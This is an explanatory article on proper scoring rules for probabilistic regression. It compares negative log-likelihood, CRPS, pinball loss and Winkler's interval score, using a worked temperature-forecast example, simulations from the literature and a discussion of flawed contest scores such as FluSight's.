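# Proper scoring rules for probabilistic regression: negative log-likelihood, CRPS and the Winkler interval score compared

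## What does it mean to score a forecast that is a whole distribution?

Regression predicts numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature or next month's sales. An ordinary regression model outputs a single value. A probabilistic model outputs either a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for every range the outcome could fall in, or an interval that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. A fruit grower worried about frost needs a probabilistic forecast because the expected temperature alone doesn't show how likely a freezing night is.

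A distribution is harder to score than a single predicted value. If a model predicts 20 °C and the thermometer reads 23 °C, the model was off by three degrees. But if the model predicts a whole distribution, there is no obvious way to subtract it from the one temperature observed. We also can't look up the true distribution afterwards, because we see only one outcome for each day.

A scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into one number. Three common ones for numerical outcomes are the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and Winkler's interval score. All three are losses here, so lower is better.

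### One temperature forecast

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's noon temperature as a normal distribution with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. Its density is the familiar bell curve:

f(y) = exp(−(y − 20)² / 8) / (2√(2π))

The curve is about 0.199 high at 20 °C and 0.027 high at 24 °C. Probability is the area under the curve, not its height, so the chance of a temperature between 19.9 and 20.1 °C is roughly 0.2 × 0.199, or 4%.

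The cumulative distribution function F(x) is the probability that the temperature will be at most x. Here F(20) = 0.5, F(22) = 0.84 and F(24) = 0.98. The quantile function is the inverse of F, so the quantile at level τ is the temperature q for which F(q) = τ. The 90% quantile of this forecast is 22.56 °C, so the model gives a 90% chance that the temperature will be at most 22.56 °C.

A central prediction interval runs between two quantiles that cut off equal probability on each side. At nominal level 1 − α, its ends are the quantiles at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. At the 90% level, α is 0.1 and the interval runs from 16.71 to 23.29 °C. A model that outputs only this interval gives much less information than one that outputs the density, since infinitely many distributions share the same 5% and 95% quantiles.

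### Why coverage and width are not enough

People who evaluate forecasts usually want them to be calibrated and sharp. A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen: it should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was a 70% chance of rain. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, whatever the outcomes. In the standard account of both, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) propose that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to being calibrated.

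"Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness" uses a simulation to show that calibration alone is a weak test. At each of 10,000 steps, the simulation draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and states exactly that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always states the long-run distribution, a normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The usual calibration check evaluates the forecast's cumulative distribution function F at each outcome and tests whether the values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters pass, even though the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals are 3.29 wide and the climatological forecaster's are 4.65 wide. A third forecaster picks at random among three wrong distributions, so every forecast is wrong, but it still departs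 from perfect calibration by at most 0.0032.

For intervals, the simplest measure of calibration is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside. A forecaster who aims for 90% should cover about 90%. But anyone can reach 90% with worthless forecasts, without knowing anything about the weather, by giving the interval from minus infinity to plus infinity on nine days out of ten and an empty interval on the tenth. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, implemented this forecaster as a baseline, with the infinite and empty sets in a fixed cycle so that the coverage error returns to exactly zero at the end of each round. This is awkward for their subject, conformal prediction, a family of methods that wrap around any model and produce sets with guaranteed coverage. A language model could cover every outcome even more simply, by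 always answering with the whole line, so *QuantSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models' numerical forecasts, pairs coverage with a form of Winkler's score.

Average coverage can hide failures in particular groups. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose blood pressure intervals hold for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. In forecasts over time, misses can bunch together in the same way, so *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) also reports the worst coverage error over windows of 100 and 250 steps. Demanding 90% coverage in each kind of case would still not rule out the nine-in-ten cheat, which covers 90% of the outcomes for young patients, old patients and everybody else. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a stronger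 result. When the inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage case by case, for every possible distribution of the data, must return sets of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α, and so does no better than the cheat.

Width alone fails more quickly. The narrowest interval is a single point, and a single point almost never contains a continuous outcome.

The natural repair is to require the right coverage and then prefer the narrowest intervals. This sounds sensible, and it is still wrong. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, tested it on a simulated series in which the next value is normal with a spread that changes from step to step. They compared three recipes for 95% intervals over 100,000 forecasts:

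| Recipe | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same long-run interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The last recipe gives the narrowest intervals on average, with practically the same coverage, because it moves its misses to the steps where covering the outcome would take the most width. When the true standard deviation is 4, its interval reaches only 1.1 standard deviations to either side and contains the outcome about 73% of the time. When the standard deviation exceeds 7.36, the interval collapses to a point, which implies complete certainty exactly when the outcome is most uncertain. The recipe makes up for the lost coverage with slightly wider intervals than necessary in the quiet periods.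 Nobody who has to act on the forecasts would want that. The interval score ranks the true quantiles first because it is proper.

### Proper scoring rules

Write S(F, y) for the loss when the forecast is F and the outcome is y. Before the outcome arrives, what matters is the expected score. If outcomes really come from a distribution G, the forecast F has the expected score

S(F, G) = E S(F, Y), where Y follows G.

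The scoring rule is proper if no forecast beats the truth on average:

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for all F and G.

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G, so that every other forecast does worse. (The inequality holds relative to some class of distributions. The CRPS, for example, needs forecasts with a finite mean.)

Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. One is the negative of the forecast density at the outcome, S(F, y) = −f(y), which gives a low loss to a forecaster who put a lot of density near the observed temperature. If the temperature is truly normal with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, forecasting that distribution gives an expected score of −0.141. Keeping the mean but claiming a standard deviation of 1 °C gives −0.178, and claiming 0.1 °C gives −0.199. The forecaster does best by pretending to know the temperature almost exactly. A network trained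 on this loss would be badly overconfident, even though its loss curve would look excellent. Taking the logarithm of the density before negating it fixes the problem and gives the NLL.

Some scores, such as the squared error of the forecast's mean, are proper but not strictly proper. The expected squared error is the true variance plus the squared difference between the forecast mean and the true mean, so in the temperature example it equals 4 + (m − 20)² for a forecast with mean m. The true forecast gets 4, the lowest possible expected score. But a forecast with mean 20 °C and a standard deviation of 10 °C also gets 4, because the squared error does not depend on the forecast's spread. The interval score is not strictly proper either, because it depends on only two quantiles. The NLL and the CRPS are strictly proper.

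Subtracting the best achievable expected score gives the excess score, which the literature also calls the divergence:

d(F, G) = S(F, G) − S(G, G).

The excess is never negative for a proper score, and for a strictly proper score it is zero only when the forecast equals G. In the squared-error example it is (m − 20)², so a forecast centred on 21 °C has an excess of 1. The other part, S(G, G), is the loss that remains even with perfect knowledge of G.

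The excess score also explains why propriety discourages misreporting. In slides from 2004, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting described a contract in which a forecaster supplies a company with probabilistic forecasts and pays a penalty S(F, y) after each outcome y. A forecaster who privately believes G expects a penalty of S(F, G) for announcing F. Announcing F instead of G therefore raises the expected penalty by d(F, G). With a strictly proper score, this increase is positive whether the forecaster shades the forecast towards caution or boldness, so only the honest report minimises the expected penalty.

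This argument assumes that the forecaster wants to minimise the expected penalty. Somebody who cares only about finishing first in a contest may prefer a gamble. The argument also holds only on average. If the temperature reaches 27 °C one day, a forecast that was far too wide will have a better NLL than the true distribution. Nor does the argument guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster with a mistaken belief will report it honestly and score badly.

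Propriety also guarantees only that the true distribution scores best in expectation. It doesn't determine how the other distributions rank, so two proper scores can disagree about which of two imperfect models is better, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

### The pinball loss

A forecast need not be a full distribution for this to work. Suppose the model states only one quantile, say the temperature that tomorrow has a 90% chance of staying below. The score for such a forecast is the pinball loss, or quantile loss. For a stated quantile q at level τ and an outcome y it is

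L(q, y) = τ (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

This loss is an absolute error that weights overshoots and undershoots differently. At τ = 0.9, it is 0.9 per degree when the outcome is above the stated quantile and 0.1 per degree when the outcome is below it. With q = 22.56 °C, the loss is 2.20 for an outcome of 25 °C and 0.26 for an outcome of 20 °C. At τ = 0.5, the weights are equal and the loss is half the absolute error.

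The claim is that the expected loss is lowest at the true quantile. Move q up a little. Outcomes above q get cheaper at rate τ and outcomes below it get dearer at rate 1 − τ, so for a continuous distribution G the slope of the expected loss is

−τ (1 − G(q)) + (1 − τ) G(q) = G(q) − τ.

The slope is negative when G(q) < τ and positive when G(q) > τ, so the minimum is where G(q) = τ, which defines the τ-quantile.

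In the temperature example, stating the true 90% quantile gives an expected loss of 0.35. Stating 24 °C gives 0.42, and stating 20 °C gives 0.80. Underestimating the quantile raises the expected loss more than overestimating it, as the penalty weights would suggest.

Gneiting and Raftery proved more generally that the quantile remains optimal if we first apply the same nondecreasing transformation to q and y, such as a logarithm when both are positive. So even a single quantile has many proper scores. The pinball loss is the one with no transformation, and it matters here because the interval score combines two pinball losses and the CRPS combines infinitely many.

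### From expected scores to averages

Expected scores require the true distribution, which nobody has. In practice one takes many forecasts F₁, …, Fₙ with their outcomes y₁, …, yₙ and computes the average

(1/n) Σ S(Fᵢ, yᵢ).

The model with the lower average score is judged better. This comparison doesn't require knowing the true distribution G, because the irreducible part S(G, G) is the same for both models as long as they forecast the same cases. Subtracting one average from the other cancels that part, so the difference estimates the difference between the models' excess scores.

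Models must be scored on cases they did not see in training. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, simulated 20 observations whose mean and variance both depend on an input, fitted several models to them, and scored the models with a rule that ranks normal forecasts exactly as the NLL does. On those 20 observations, the most flexible model averaged 0.94, better than the 1.00 of the true model that had generated the data. No model can beat the true one in expectation under a proper score; the flexible model had adapted to the noise. On 2,000 new observations, the flexible model averaged 1.51 and the true one 1.08. A model that ignored the input went from 1.23 to 6.35. The new inputs covered a range twice as wide as the old ones, so some of the worsening comes from extrapolation rather than overfitting.

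### Origins, and a warning about signs

The subject began in weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed a squared-error score for probabilities of events such as rain. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. Robert Winkler's 1972 paper is the usual source for the interval score, although Gneiting and Raftery also trace the idea to Dunsmore (1968). Most of the early rules dealt with discrete outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976), James Matheson and Winkler developed families of rules for continuous outcomes, including the CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery brought the theory together in a 2005 report, which became a journal article in 2007 and is still the standard reference.

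The 2005 report treats scores as rewards, so higher is better and the inequality for propriety is reversed. The interval scores in the table above appear in that report as −9.55, −16.09 and −10.64. Waghmare and Ziegel note that most of the newer literature uses losses. Multiplying by −1 converts one convention into the other, but if a formula that follows one convention is copied unchanged into code written for the other, the code will select the worst model.

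## What does the negative log-likelihood reward and penalise?

The negative log-likelihood is the easiest of the three scores to write down. For a forecast with density f and an outcome y, it is

NLL(f, y) = −log f(y),

where log is the natural logarithm. The more density the forecast had at the temperature that occurred, the lower the loss. Doubling that density lowers the loss by log 2, about 0.69, whether it rises from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Under the improper score −f(y), the second change would be worth almost nothing.

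For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, the formula becomes

NLL = log s + (y − m)² / (2s²) + ½ log 2π.

The first term penalises width. The second is half the square of the standardised error, which is the number of standard deviations by which the forecast missed. The last is a constant, about 0.92. A smaller s reduces the first term but increases the penalty for every miss.

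The earlier forecast, with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, can't score below 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.61, which it gets if the temperature is exactly 20 °C. An outcome of 23 °C is 1.5 standard deviations away and adds 1.125, for a total of 2.74. An outcome of 30 °C is five standard deviations away and adds 12.5, for a total of 14.1. (Choosing a model's parameters to minimise the total NLL on the training data is maximum likelihood estimation.)

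### The excess score

If outcomes come from a distribution with density g, the excess score of the forecast f is

d(F, G) = ∫ g(y) log( g(y) / f(y) ) dy.

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the true density g to the forecast density f. It is never negative. Since log x ≤ x − 1, the integral of g log(f/g), which is the negative of the divergence, is at most the integral of f − g over the region where g is positive. That integral is at most zero because both densities integrate to one. The divergence is zero only if f and g agree almost everywhere, so the NLL is strictly proper.

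When both distributions are normal, the truth with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

d = log(s/σ) + (σ² + (m − μ)²) / (2s²) − ½.

In the temperature example, the true distribution has an expected score of 2.11. A forecast centred one degree too high adds 0.125 to that. A forecast with the right mean adds 0.81 if its standard deviation is 1 °C, but only 0.32 if it is 4 °C. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that this heavier penalty for narrow than for wide normal forecasts holds in general.

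The divergence therefore changes if the forecast and the truth are swapped. The economist Reinhard Selten criticised the logarithmic score for this in 1998. He argued that if one of two theories is right and nobody knows which, a fair measure should put the wrong one equally far from the truth in either case. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, rejects this requirement because, together with axioms that he accepts, it leads to the quadratic score, which is Brier's squared error summed over all possible outcomes. Two forecasters can, for example, have equal excess quadratic scores for two independent events, one each. If each then adds a perfectly accurate forecast of the other's event, their excess scores can become different. Under the NLL, the accurate addition leaves each excess score unchanged, because the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum.

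### Only the density at the outcome counts

The NLL is a local score, meaning that it depends on the forecast only through the density at the outcome. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two forecasts of the number of goals in a football match. Both give a probability of 0.35 to two goals, which is the number scored. One forecast puts most of the remaining probability on nearby results and the other puts a lot of it on results far away, but both get the same loss, −log 0.35 = 1.05.

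Essentially no other smooth proper score has this property. Three possible outcomes are enough to see why. Suppose the loss is h(q), where q is the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. With true probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and forecast probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃, the expected loss is

p₁h(q₁) + p₂h(q₂) + p₃h(q₃).

Now move a sliver of forecast probability from outcome 3 to outcome 1. The expected loss changes at the rate p₁h′(q₁) − p₃h′(q₃). If the score is proper, the truth minimises the expected loss, so this rate must be zero when the forecast equals the truth:

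p₁h′(p₁) = p₃h′(p₃).

The same must hold for any two probabilities that sum to less than 1, so p·h′(p) must equal the same number, −c, for every p. Then h′(p) = −c/p, and h(p) is −c log p plus a constant. The argument fails with only two outcomes, because p₃ is then 1 − p₁ and the equation only relates each probability to its complement, a weaker condition that Brier's score satisfies.

McCutcheon gives this proof, credits the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), and shows that with three or more outcomes it holds even without assuming smoothness. José Bernardo proved the version for densities in 1979. Gneiting and Raftery also allow the score to include a term that depends only on the outcome, but this term is the same for every forecast, so it can't affect a comparison.

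More scores are possible if a score can also use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, found such rules for every even number of derivatives and none for odd numbers. The best known is the Hyvärinen score, which uses two derivatives. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that it works even when the density is known only up to a constant factor, so it is useful for models whose normalising constant takes too much computation.

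The main argument for locality comes from Bayesian statistics. Someone undecided between models A and B should, after seeing y, multiply the odds on A by A's density at y divided by B's. The logarithm of that ratio is B's NLL minus A's. If A's total NLL over a test set is lower by 3, the odds on A have risen by a factor of e³, about 20. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that no other proper score agrees with this way of weighing forecasters.

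McCutcheon adds a thought experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy puts the chance of a six, if the die is rolled, at one in three, and Beatrice puts it at one in two. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. The quadratic score still gives Amy a larger loss (0.14) than Beatrice (0.135), which is unfair because their forecasts differ only on the die.

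A non-local score can also penalise a forecaster more heavily than another who gave the right answer less probability. For example, on a multiple-choice question with four options, one student gives the correct option 50% and one wrong option the other 50%. A second student gives the correct option 49% and splits the rest evenly among the wrong options. The quadratic loss is 0.50 for the first student and 0.35 for the second. Bickel expects students to find this unfair, but the effect rarely matters over a whole exam. In five years of a Stanford course, with 1,030 students, the quadratic and logarithmic scores ranked the students almost identically on total marks (a rank correlation of 0.991). On single questions the correlation fell as low as 0.906.

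These arguments treat the outcomes as labels without an order. Temperatures have an order, and a forecaster who expected 24 °C when it turned out to be 23 °C was nearly right for most purposes. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasts of a count, interpreted as the number of hospital beds needed on a future day. Forecast F has mean 60 and standard deviation 31, and forecast G has mean 80 and standard deviation 26.8. The count turns out to be 190. F gets the better NLL, 9.37 against 9.69, because its wider distribution has slightly more probability at 190. But a hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under F and 128 under G. Both numbers are far too low, but G would have been more useful. Bracher and colleagues cite Winkler's view that local scores suit inference, while sensitivity to distance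 makes sense for many decisions.

The difference shrinks over many forecasts. If values near the observed one really were likely, they will occur on other days, and a forecaster who habitually puts probability in the wrong region will be penalised then. Locality matters most when there are few outcomes, or when outcomes fall far out in the tails, where similar values rarely recur.

### The penalty for surprise

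For a normal forecast, the penalty grows with the square of the error because of the normal distribution's thin tails, not because of the NLL itself. The table compares the normal temperature forecast with a heavier-tailed bell curve, a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and standard deviation.

| Outcome | NLL, normal forecast | NLL, t forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 1.61 | 1.33 |
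| 23 °C | 2.74 | 3.21 |
| 30 °C | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 40 °C | 51.6 | 11.2 |

If temperatures are normally distributed, the t forecast scores only about 0.04 worse per day on average than the normal forecast. On a single day of 30 °C, its score is 6.3 better, which offsets roughly 150 ordinary days. So one outlier can decide which of two models has the better average NLL.

The loss is infinite when the outcome falls where the forecast density is zero. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly between 15 and 25 °C gets an infinite loss if the temperature is 25.1 °C, and the average loss is then infinite however good the other forecasts are.

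Some people regard this severity as a virtue, since it forces forecasters to think about rare events. McCutcheon finds the infinite penalty fair because a person who gave an event zero probability would accept any number of bets against it, and lose them all if it happened. Small probabilities are treated much less harshly than zero. If an event with a stated chance of one in a trillion happens, the forecast receives a large but finite penalty of 27.6. Severity can also be useful in practice. Bosse and colleagues suggest the logarithmic score for forecasts of hospital capacity, where too much caution may be better than too much confidence, and Bracher and colleagues consider it appropriate when a single misguided forecast would have very serious consequences.

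Selten saw the same property as a defect. He wrote that under this score, wrongly assigning zero probability to an extremely improbable event is "an unforgivable sin". He also objected to the score's sensitivity to tiny probabilities. There is usually no good theoretical reason to choose 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰, but if the event happens, the choice changes the loss by 11.5, which can determine which of two theories scores better.

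McCutcheon replies that such differences hardly matter on average. Suppose a coin lands on its edge once in 100,000 tosses. A forecaster who gives this a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ has an expected score only about 0.0001 per toss worse than one who gives the true probability, 10⁻⁵. Even with a forecast of 10⁻⁵⁰, the difference is only about 0.001. This is correct, but people compare models on finite test sets. In a thousand tosses the coin will probably never land on its edge, and the mistake will not worsen the score. If it does so once, the forecaster who said 10⁻⁵⁰ ends up about 0.1 per toss behind the one who said 10⁻⁵.

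Selten's worry is more serious in regression, where every forecast has tails and few modellers have evidence about them. At 30 °C, the density is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ under the normal forecast above and about 4 × 10⁻⁴ under the t forecast, yet the modeller probably chose between the two shapes for convenience.

### Units, samples and repeated values

A density is probability per unit, so its value depends on the unit. A Celsius degree spans 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees, so converting the forecast and the outcome to Fahrenheit divides the density by 1.8 and adds log 1.8, about 0.59, to every NLL. The NLL of the 23 °C outcome rises from 2.74 to 3.33. In units of 100 °C, it would be −1.87. A negative NLL therefore doesn't indicate an error, and zero has no special meaning.

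Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds the same constant to every model's NLL, so the differences between models stay the same but the percentage differences change. A model that averages 2.1 in Celsius is 4.5% better than one that averages 2.2, but only 3.6% better in Fahrenheit. Anyone comparing NLLs from two publications should check whether both computed them in the original units or after rescaling the data. Nonlinear changes of scale also preserve the differences. If a company forecasts the logarithm of its sales, converting the forecast density back to sales adds log y to every model's loss on an observation with sales y, so the ranking stays the same.

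The NLL also needs a density, which many forecasts don't provide. A weather model or a Bayesian simulation often produces random draws, which the evaluator must smooth into a density, usually by placing a small bell curve on each draw and averaging the curves. Bosse and colleagues show that the resulting scores can be far off when there are few draws, much more so than CRPS scores. Their software doesn't compute the NLL for sampled forecasts of discrete quantities.

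Smoothing distorts the NLL most in the tails. Suppose 1,000 draws from the temperature forecast have a maximum of 26.5 °C, which is typical, and the outcome is 30 °C. Smoothing the draws with bell curves of standard deviation 0.5 °C, a common choice for this many draws, gives an NLL of about 32. A standard deviation of 1 °C gives about 14, which is close to the true value. At 0.5 °C, the evaluator's choice of smoothing therefore adds more to the loss than the forecast does.

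Forecasts reported as quantiles have the same problem. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked each team for 23 quantiles. Bracher and colleagues note that these do not determine a logarithmic score. The evaluator can interpolate between quantiles, but has no information about how the 1% of probability beyond each outermost quantile is distributed.

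The negative log-likelihood also fails when the data contain repeated values. Suppose a weather station reports whole degrees, and a model adds a spike to its ordinary forecast by spreading 1% of its probability over a strip one millionth of a degree wide around exactly 20 °C. Inside the strip the density is at least 10,000, so every day with a recorded 20 °C scores −9.2 or lower. On other days the spike raises the score by only 0.01. Shrinking the strip to 10⁻²⁰ degrees lowers the score on 20 °C days to −41.4 or below, and narrower strips lower it further without limit. This improvement comes from the station's rounding, not from a better forecast of the weather. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a 2005 competition on predictive uncertainty.

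Propriety doesn't prevent it, because the recorded temperatures have no density and so fall outside the class of distributions for which the NLL is proper. Scoring the probability of the recorded value fixes the problem. A reading of 23 °C means a temperature between 22.5 and 23.5 °C. The original forecast gives that range a probability of 6.6%, for a loss of 2.72, and a spike can no longer help. Scores that use the cumulative distribution function also avoid the problem.

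### Repairs that break propriety

Organisers may limit the score to avoid infinite penalties. In FluSight, the influenza forecasting contest of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, teams gave probabilities for bins, such as ranges of flu activity. The organisers truncated the logarithmic score at −10, which caps the loss at 10. Bracher and colleagues note that the truncated score is no longer proper.

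Suppose a forecaster believes a bin has a small probability p but reports zero. If the outcome falls in that bin, her loss is the capped value of 10 rather than −log p, so misreporting raises her expected loss by p(10 + log p), or by nothing if −log p already exceeds 10. But she can then scale up all the other probabilities by 1/(1 − p), which lowers her expected loss by about p. Misreporting therefore helps her whenever 10 + log p is less than 1, which means any p below e⁻⁹, or about 0.00012. The gain is tiny, about 0.001 per forecast with a hundred bins at 0.00001 each. Even so, the cap defeats the purpose of using a logarithmic score, because it is now best to call very unlikely events impossible.

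The other repair, a multi-bin score that FluSight used until the 2018/2019 edition, did more harm. It took the logarithm of the total probability in the observed bin and its neighbours up to a set distance, because the organisers wanted to give credit for forecasts that were close enough for practical purposes. Suppose there are three bins with true probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and immediate neighbours count. A forecast of the true probabilities has a loss of zero if the outcome falls in the middle bin and −log 0.75 = 0.29 otherwise, so its expected loss is 0.14. A forecast that puts all its probability on the middle bin always has a loss of zero. The score therefore favours complete certainty about an outcome that happens half the time. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 1999 weather score that has the same flaw because it adds up the forecast density in a neighbourhood of the outcome.

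Both aims have safer solutions. An organiser who doesn't care about small differences can announce wider bins in advance and apply the ordinary logarithmic score to them. A forecaster who wants to avoid infinite losses can mix a little of a very broad distribution into the forecast before submitting it. Giving 1% weight to a uniform distribution from −50 to 50 °C adds at most 0.01 to the loss per day and keeps the loss below 9.3 anywhere in that range. The forecaster has to do this herself, because if the organiser mixes the same 1% into every submission, forecasters do best by subtracting it beforehand wherever possible, which makes the score improper again.

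## What does the continuous ranked probability score reward and penalise?

The NLL uses the forecast density at a single point. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's whole cumulative distribution function F with the outcome. To make the two comparable, turn the outcome y into a step function H(x), which is 0 for x below y and 1 from y upwards. This is the distribution function that somebody who knew the temperature in advance would have stated. The CRPS is the squared gap between the two curves, integrated over all temperatures:

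CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx.

The CRPS is zero only if the forecast put all its probability on the value that occurred. Two equivalent formulas each make a different property of the score easy to see.

### A Brier score at every threshold

The CRPS adds up Brier's squared errors for yes-or-no forecasts of whether the outcome will be at or below a threshold, over all thresholds. For example, the forecast from the earlier sections, with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, gives a probability of 0.84 that the temperature will be at most 22 °C. If the thermometer reads 23 °C, this did not happen, and the squared error is 0.84² = 0.71. The forecast also gave a probability of 0.98 that the temperature would be at most 24 °C, which did happen, so the squared error at that threshold is only 0.0005.

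The word "ranked" comes from an older score for ordered categories. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the Python library scoringrules, gives an example with three ordered categories in which the third occurs. One forecaster was certain of the first category and another of the second. The Brier score gives both the same loss, although the second forecaster was closer. The ranked probability score applies the squared error to cumulative probabilities instead, and gives them losses of 2 and 1 respectively. The CRPS extends this to infinitely many categories.

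The threshold form also gives the shortest proof that the score is proper. If outcomes come from G, the temperature stays at or below x with probability G(x), and the expected squared error at that threshold is

(F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)).

The forecaster can only influence the first part, which is smallest when F(x) = G(x). Integrating it over all thresholds gives the excess score:

d(F, G) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

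If F and G differ anywhere, they differ over some interval, so the excess is positive. It also stays the same if the forecast and the truth are swapped, a symmetry that Selten found lacking in the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the square root of the excess is a true distance between distributions.

In the temperature example, forecasting the true distribution gives an expected CRPS of 1.13 °C. A forecast centred one degree too high adds 0.14 °C. With the right mean, a standard deviation of 1 °C adds 0.09 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C adds 0.18 °C. The wide forecast's penalty is exactly twice the narrow one's because swapping the stated and true standard deviations leaves the penalty unchanged. Stating 4 °C when the truth is 2 °C therefore adds as much as stating 2 °C when the truth is 4 °C, which is the narrow case with every temperature difference doubled. The NLL,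 by contrast, penalises the narrow forecast more.

### Distance to the outcome minus half the spread

Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast. Then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

To derive this from the squared gap, note that the distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds between them. Their step functions differ by exactly 1 on that stretch and agree everywhere else, so the distance is also the integral of the squared difference between the step functions. Apply this to the draw X and the outcome y. At threshold x, the step function of X equals 1 with probability F, so its expected squared difference from H is F − 2FH + H. For two independent draws, the expected squared difference is 2F(1 − F). Subtracting half of the second from the first gives

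∫ (F − 2FH + H − F + F²) dx = ∫ (F² − 2FH + H) dx,

and because H is always 0 or 1, H equals H², which makes the integrand (F − H)².

The distance term penalises probability far from the outcome. On its own it would reward false certainty, because the best forecast would be a single point at the median. The spread term lowers the loss for wider forecasts by just enough to make the true distribution optimal. A forecaster cannot lower the loss simply by making the spread enormous, a concern raised in *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025), a memo from the European weather centre ECMWF. Widening the forecast also moves its draws away from the outcome. When the outcome is at the centre of a normal forecast, each extra degree of standard deviation adds 0.80 °C to the distance term, while the spread term subtracts only 0.56 °C. Widening a normal forecast lowers its CRPS only if the outcome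 was more than 0.83 standard deviations from the mean.

The memo also describes the CRPS as the area between the two curves, which isn't quite right because the CRPS squares the gap between them before integrating. Without the squaring, the area is E|X − y|, the distance term alone. Under that score, the true temperature distribution would average 2.26 °C, worse than the 1.60 °C average of a forecaster who said "20 °C".

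### A pinball loss at every level

The last form uses quantiles. Write q_τ for the forecast's quantile at level τ and L for the pinball loss. Then

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ L(q_τ, y) dτ.

At thresholds x below the outcome y, the squared gap is F(x)², which equals the integral of 2τ over all levels τ from 0 to F(x). Each level τ whose quantile q_τ is below y therefore contributes at every threshold from q_τ to y, adding 2τ(y − q_τ) in total. Above the outcome, the gap is 1 − F(x), and the same argument gives 2(1 − τ)(q_τ − y) for each quantile above y. Both contributions are twice the pinball loss at level τ.

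The factor of 2 is easy to omit. scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts* leaves it out of the integral but includes it in the formula for samples. A point forecast can be used to check the factor, because all its quantiles equal the same number q. The pinball losses then average half of |y − q|, and doubling that average gives the correct score, |y − q|.

This form is convenient when a model outputs only quantiles. An average over a finite set of quantile levels approximates the CRPS, and the weighted interval score used in epidemiology is one such average.

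### The temperature example

For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, the integral has a closed form. With z = (y − m)/s, and with Φ and φ for the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution,

CRPS = s [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ].

An outcome of 23 °C is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and scores 2 × (1.300 + 0.259 − 0.564) = 1.99 °C. The table gives scores for other outcomes and for the heavier-tailed t forecast from the previous section, which has the same mean and standard deviation.

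| Outcome | Absolute error of "20 °C" | CRPS, normal forecast | CRPS, t forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0 °C | 0.47 °C | 0.37 °C |
| 23 °C | 3 °C | 1.99 °C | 2.11 °C |
| 30 °C | 10 °C | 8.87 °C | 8.97 °C |
| 40 °C | 20 °C | 18.87 °C | 18.96 °C |

Far from the centre, the CRPS of the normal forecast is the absolute error minus 1.13 °C, so it grows linearly, whereas the NLL of the same forecast grows with the square of the error. The CRPS also grows linearly for forecasts of other shapes. As the outcome y rises, the CRPS changes at the rate 2F(y) − 1, the forecast probability below y minus the probability above it. This rate lies between −1 and 1, so an extra degree of error never adds more than one degree to the CRPS.

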